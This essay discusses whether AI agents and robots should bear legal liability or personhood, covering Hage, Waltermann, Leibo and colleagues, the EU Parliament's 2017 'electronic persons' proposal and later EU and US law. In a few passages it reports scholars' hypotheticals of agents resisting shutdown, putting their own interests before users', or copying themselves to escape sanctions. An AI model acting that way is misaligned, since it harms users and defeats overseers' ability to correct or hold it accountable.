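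Results from a public goods game are less encouraging. Four players decide how many tokens to put into a common pot, and in one version they can pay to punish each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raised human contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of language-model agents, whatever the size of the model.

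In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that a sanction can deter an AI agent, even one that is not conscious, if it obstructs the agent's goals and the agent knows about it. The market experiments fit this explanation because the agents' task was to make money and the penalties threatened their profits. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom for themselves, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them. Designing them to value these things could be dangerous, because an agent that valued its own money might put its interests before its user's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

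None of these experiments tested whether a court judgment against an AI agent would change what it does in later cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says it is unknown whether even disapproval from other AI agents has a lasting effect. The evidence so far supports Hage's claim that a program can take sanctions into account, but not the claim that holding the program itself legally liable would improve its behaviour.

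### Whether people would accept liable machines

Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec object that the law depends on how ordinary people understand behaviour, so it has to use everyday ideas such as intention and belief. If a criminal code replaced "intention" with a description of blood pressure in parts of the brain, nobody could follow it, however good the science. They agree with Hage that a lack of free will does not rule out liability, and that a legislature could technically make machines liable. But they think that people would find liable machines similarly hard to understand, and that the rules would exist on paper without working in practice.

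They imagine a likeable and helpful Mr Y, who turns out to be an android. They expect most people to stop feeling sympathy or gratitude towards him and to regard him as no more blameworthy than a falling stone. They think companies are different because human beings are always behind a company's acts. They accept that everyday ideas about machines may change.

In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (2021), Waltermann, a legal scholar at Maastricht, treats this as an untested prediction about whether such rules would work. Waltermann expects the opposite, partly because people readily ascribe intentions to machines and partly because the law influences how people think. The example of Mr Y also concerns sympathy and blame, which an injured pedestrian seeking compensation may not need.

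Waltermann's article answers three objections to holding AI systems liable. One is that the law cannot do so because they are not real agents. Waltermann replies that the law is a social construct and that medieval courts tried animals for crimes. Another objection is that the law should hold only real agents liable. Waltermann responds with evidence that people often misjudge their own agency. In one experiment, participants asked to choose which finger to move reported having made the choice themselves, even though magnetic stimulation of the brain had determined which one moved. Waltermann argues that the intuition that humans are real agents and machines are not is too unreliable to settle the matter alone, but does not claim that such findings disprove real agency.

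The last objection is that people would escape liability by shifting it to the machine. Waltermann points out that tort law can already hold several parties liable for the same damage. Under the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding guidelines, the victim may then claim the full amount from any of them. So the pedestrian could sue the operator as well as the robot.

This works only if the operator is also liable, and in that case the robot's liability may add little for the pedestrian. The robot's liability matters most where no human is liable. Waltermann gives an example from German contract law, in which a program causes a breach of contract but its operator has not violated any duty. The other party then bears the loss.

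### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider the more extreme case of an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent causes harm, there may be nobody else to sue. They compare the agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when the owner is far away or hard to identify.

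"A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood" defines personhood as a bundle of obligations, including what the entity owes others and what others owe it. The entity must also be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. A society can give different AI systems different parts of the bundle. For example, it could make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a right to vote. The paper also suggests a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master gave a slave for doing business and that limited the master's liability. In the modern version, an AI agent could be required to hold registered capital or insurance.

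The purposes they give for sanctions overlap with Hage's. Sanctions can deter other agents, satisfy people's desire for justice, and remove or correct a faulty system. Shutting a system down protects people even if the system never understood the threat, so this argument for some form of sanction does not depend on Hage's uncertain assumption that machines respond to liability.

Leibo and colleagues go further than Hage on philosophical questions. Hage contrasts attributed agency with a reality that exists independently of anyone's mind, while they reject the search for what an AI system really is and ask only which description would be useful. This disagreement makes little difference to whether a court should be able to seize an AI agent's funds. But by calling any bundle of rights or responsibilities a form of personhood, they blur the difference between making something liable and making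 it a person. On Kurki's bundle theory, a system that courts could only sanction would presumably not be a legal person.

### What connects liability and personhood

Legal personhood and liability are separate, so an argument for one is not yet an argument for the other. An infant is a legal person but may be too young to be liable for damage, and a court can order the destruction of a dangerous machine without treating it as a person. Hage's reasons for liability are its effects on behaviour and public satisfaction, and these do not show that an AI system should be able to marry or claim damages for an injury.

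How much legal personhood a robot needs to be held liable depends on the sanction. A robot that owes compensation must be able to have obligations, and it can pay only if it has assets that count as its own. Someone must also be able to sue it. These are parts of legal personhood, and under Hage's theory of legal status a valid rule could give a robot each of them. Retraining a system or withdrawing its permission to operate requires much less.

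Arbel and colleagues propose a type of company, the "A-corp", that humans would own but AI systems would run. It could own property and be sued, and a digital certificate would show which actions were the company's. The AI systems would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so the prospect of a judgment against it would give them a reason to be careful. The proposal is a case for limited personhood as a means to effective liability, though it raises Kolt's worry about giving AI agents their own financial interests.

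Deterrence also depends on sanctioning the right target. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, and if Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. AI agents make the problem worse because they can copy themselves. Leibo and colleagues warn that a sanctioned agent could create a copy with new credentials and carry on, much as the owners of a failed company can escape its debts by starting another.

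## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

The best-known official suggestion that robots might become legal persons comes from the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. The resolution did not change the law. The Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation, so it asked the European Commission, which can, to propose rules on robots. In paragraph 59 it called on the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" to the problem of liability and listed several. The last, 59(f), is to eventually give robots a legal status of their own, so that at least the most advanced autonomous robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

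### What the Parliament asked for

The other options in paragraph 59 do not require a new kind of person:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out, as they already do for cars
- a compensation fund, which would pay for damage that insurance did not cover and could have other purposes too
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance
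- a choice between one fund for all smart autonomous robots and a fund for each category, with either a one-off fee or regular contributions
- a public register linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could find out who had contributed and how far the fund was liable for property damage.

The Parliament was more definite about insurance than about electronic persons. An annex on what the legislation should contain includes compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but not electronic persons. Paragraph 56 adds that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Mady Delvaux, the member of the Parliament most closely associated with the proposal for electronic persons, was not sure it was a good idea. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, reports that her main aim was to start a public debate.

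The adopted text is also narrower than an earlier draft. ITPro's *Should working robots be considered "electronic persons"?* quotes the draft, which would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to pay for damage. The final version keeps only that obligation. In terms of Hage's diagram of a legal status, the Parliament named one consequence and a vague ground, being among "the most sophisticated" robots. On Kurki's bundle theory, an electronic person with only this obligation would hardly be a legal person.

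The Parliament's proposed definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which seems to exclude programs that trade shares or negotiate contracts online. Hage's "autonomous agents" include such programs, because he thinks having a body makes no fundamental difference to liability.

Hage's 2017 article on liability does not cite the resolution, and he does not seem to have commented on it anywhere else. His working paper on the same subject dates from December 2016, two months before the vote. Waltermann, his colleague at Maastricht, cites the resolution in her 2021 article and thanks Hage for his comments on the article, but the acknowledgement does not indicate his view of electronic persons. His theory can still be applied to the objections others have raised.

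### Objections about what a robot is

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. Delcker counted 156 signatories from 14 countries in April. The number had reached 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a legal scholar who decided to sign.

The signatories reject the Parliament's reason for considering the idea, which they take to be that nobody could prove who was liable for damage by a self-learning robot. They think this overestimates what robots can do and owes something to science fiction. They then argue that no existing model of legal status would suit a robot. UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the letter, which considers three models:

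- A robot with the status of a natural person would have human rights, such as rights to dignity and citizenship, and this would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- A company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
- A trust, in which one person manages property for the benefit of another, is complicated, would not settle who is liable, and would still need a human trustee.

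In their argument about human rights, the signatories assume that a legal status comes with a fixed set of consequences. On Hage's account, a status has only the consequences that rules attach to it, so a legislature could make a robot liable for damage without giving it a right to dignity. The Charter could still matter, because a statute that conflicts with higher law could be invalid. But the signatories do not explain how an obligation only to pay compensation would conflict with anyone's human rights. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that their argument was circular, since it amounts to saying that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights.

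The argument about companies has a similar weakness. A statute can appoint a human being to act for a robot, as the imaginary statute on delivery robots appoints their operators. Delvaux said that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. If nobody is appointed, somebody injured by the robot may not know whom to sue or negotiate with. This is a good reason to appoint a representative, but it does not show that a robot cannot be a legal person. The complaint about trusts was practical to begin with.

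A study for the Parliament had already objected more directly to giving personality to something that is neither alive nor conscious. According to Pinsent Masons' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, the study called the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". If this means that the law cannot make such a thing a person, it contradicts Hage's theory, under which a rule can attach a legal status to almost any fact. It may instead mean that the law should not do so, perhaps because people would come to think less of human beings. Hage's theory does not refute that, but anyone making this argument has to explain why such an effect is likely or why it would matter.

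Waltermann and Caroline Cauffman met both kinds of objection when they organised debates on robot personhood at a Dutch conference in 2019. In Maastricht University's *Should robots be given legal personhood?*, they write that many participants who were not lawyers took personhood to mean being treated like a human being. Some became more open to the idea after hearing that legislators can give personhood to "anybody or anything" and have long given it to companies, but they still wanted to know what problem it would solve.

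One objection about what the law can do still applies on Hage's account, namely that the EU may lack the competence to give robots legal personality. Sybe de Vries raised this question at a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018. The most likely basis would be the EU's power to harmonise national laws for the internal market, but the RENFORCE author reports that an entirely new civil-law regime for robots would be hard to base on that power. Without the competence, the EU would be in the same position as the gardening club that declares something to be a legal person. The obstacle would lie in the EU's treaties, so a national parliament might not face it.

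### Objections about who would pay

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant criticized electronic persons in a 2017 article, published directly after Hage's in the same journal volume. They accept that a legal system could make a robot a legal person. They call legal personality a fiction, while Hage would call it a fact that rules create, but their case does not depend on this difference. They argue that people would use electronic persons to avoid liability, and that a robot nobody else is responsible for might violate people's rights and never be held accountable.

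Their main example is the International Tin Council, an organisation that a group of states set up and used to try to corner the world tin market. It borrowed money, the price of tin collapsed, and it could not pay its debts. The creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but the British House of Lords rejected their claim because their contracts were with the Council, which was a separate legal person. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company and hold the people behind it liable, but they rarely do. If nobody has directed a robot since it was built, there may be no one behind it to hold liable.

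Suppose an electronic person injures a pedestrian, causing €100,000 in damage, but has only €30,000. The table shows who would bear the cost, assuming the owner can pay, the robot has no other debts, and the insurance has no excess.

| Who is liable | Insurance | Robot pays | Insurer pays | Owner pays | Pedestrian bears |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the robot | None | €30,000 | €0 | €0 | €70,000 |
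| Only the robot | Up to €50,000 | €30,000 | €50,000 | €0 | €20,000 |
| Only the robot | Up to €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Robot and owner | None | €30,000 | €0 | €70,000 | €0 |
| Only the owner, because the robot is not a person | None | €0 | €0 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Nobody | None | €0 | €0 | €0 | €100,000 |

Whether electronic personhood helps the pedestrian depends on whose liability, if any, it replaces. If the owner would otherwise have been liable, making only the robot liable moves €70,000 of the loss from the owner to the pedestrian. If nobody would otherwise have been liable, for instance because owners are liable only if careless and this one was careful, the pedestrian gains €30,000. Making both liable protects the pedestrian fully, but the robot's liability may then change little, since the owner probably supplied its €30,000. Insurance for the full amount would also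 protect the pedestrian, and a legislature can require it without making the robot a person, as with cars.

The Parliament partly anticipated the shortfall. In paragraph 52 of the resolution, it asks that future legislation not restrict damages merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except in cases of property damage. This would entitle the pedestrian to a judgment for €100,000, but a robot with €30,000 still could not pay it. The insurance and the fund in the annex would help the pedestrian more than the judgment would.

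The shortfall also affects how careful owners are. Suppose the chance of this accident is one in ten each year and a €5,000 sensor would prevent it. The sensor is worth buying, because the expected damage is €10,000. But an owner who can lose only the robot's €30,000 has an expected loss of €3,000 and would save money by not buying it. An insurer could correct this by reducing the premium by more than €5,000 for robots with the sensor. Hage justifies liability by its effects, so by his own standard this weaker incentive to prevent accidents is a strong reason against making only the robot liable.

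Companies create much the same problem. A delivery firm could already put each robot into a separate company with €30,000 in the bank, and would normally lose no more than that. Supporters of electronic persons often point to companies. Delcker quotes the Milan lawyer Stefania Lucchetti, who thinks holding manufacturers or owners liable will stop working once robots are fully autonomous, and that robots should have a personality "like companies have". But the comparison is no reason to create another way of avoiding debts. A company also has directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish.

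Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, replies to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that a robot need not be a legal person to make binding contracts. Enslaved people in ancient Rome were not legal persons, but they could do business that bound others. Pagallo thinks the worry about accountability has some merit, but that critics confuse being an accountable agent with being a person. He considers it an empirical question whether either status is useful in civil law, as Hage does with liability. He therefore recommends limited legal experiments and mentions Japan's special zones for testing robots.

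### EU liability law since 2017

The Commission did not take up the idea. Pagallo notes that, in its announcement on AI of 25 April 2018, the Commission promised guidance on product liability and did not mention electronic persons.

The Parliament abandoned the proposal in 2020. In its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, which passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, it declared that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. It also asked for a regulation on claims against the operators of AI systems. Under the proposed rules, operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had not been careless (CMS, *Regulating high-risk AI*). If the robot in the example counted as high-risk, its operator would owe the pedestrian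 the full €100,000.

The EU has not enacted that regulation, but it has revised its 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers and certain other businesses liable for harm from defective products. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an official summary of the 2024 version, the new rules take better account of products with digital features, and "product" now includes software. They apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Under these rules, the pedestrian can claim from the manufacturer only if a defect in the robot or its software caused the injury.

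The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped people whose claims depended on somebody's fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mostly on each member state's law. Where that law makes neither the owner nor anyone else liable, the pedestrian is in the position shown in the last row of the table.

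### Laws that deny AI personhood

In contrast to the Parliament's 2017 suggestion, some American states have barred legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to AI, non-human animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI and a long list of other things, including bodies of water and plants. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from owning property.

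On Hage's account, a rule can withhold a status as well as confer one, and withholding a status can have an effect even if no rule has conferred it. Under Hage's constructivism, an AI system might already be a legal person without a statute that made it one, for example because there were good reasons to read "person" broadly in existing law. A rule like Idaho's removes that possibility until a later legislature repeals the rule or makes an exception to it.

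Utah's wording also raises the question of whether a city lacks the competence to make an AI system a legal person or has a duty not to do so, a distinction Hage draws. If the city lacks the competence, its attempt has no effect. If it has the competence but also a duty not to use it, the attempt succeeds and the city has broken the law. Legislators who want to rule out AI personhood presumably intend the attempt to have no effect.

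Ohio's proposed declaration that AI systems are non-sentient is different, because whether a system can feel anything does not depend on what a legislature declares. At most, the declaration could require courts to treat AI systems as non-sentient. Ohio could deny them legal personhood without it, because a legislature can withhold personhood from sentient beings, as most legal systems do with animals.
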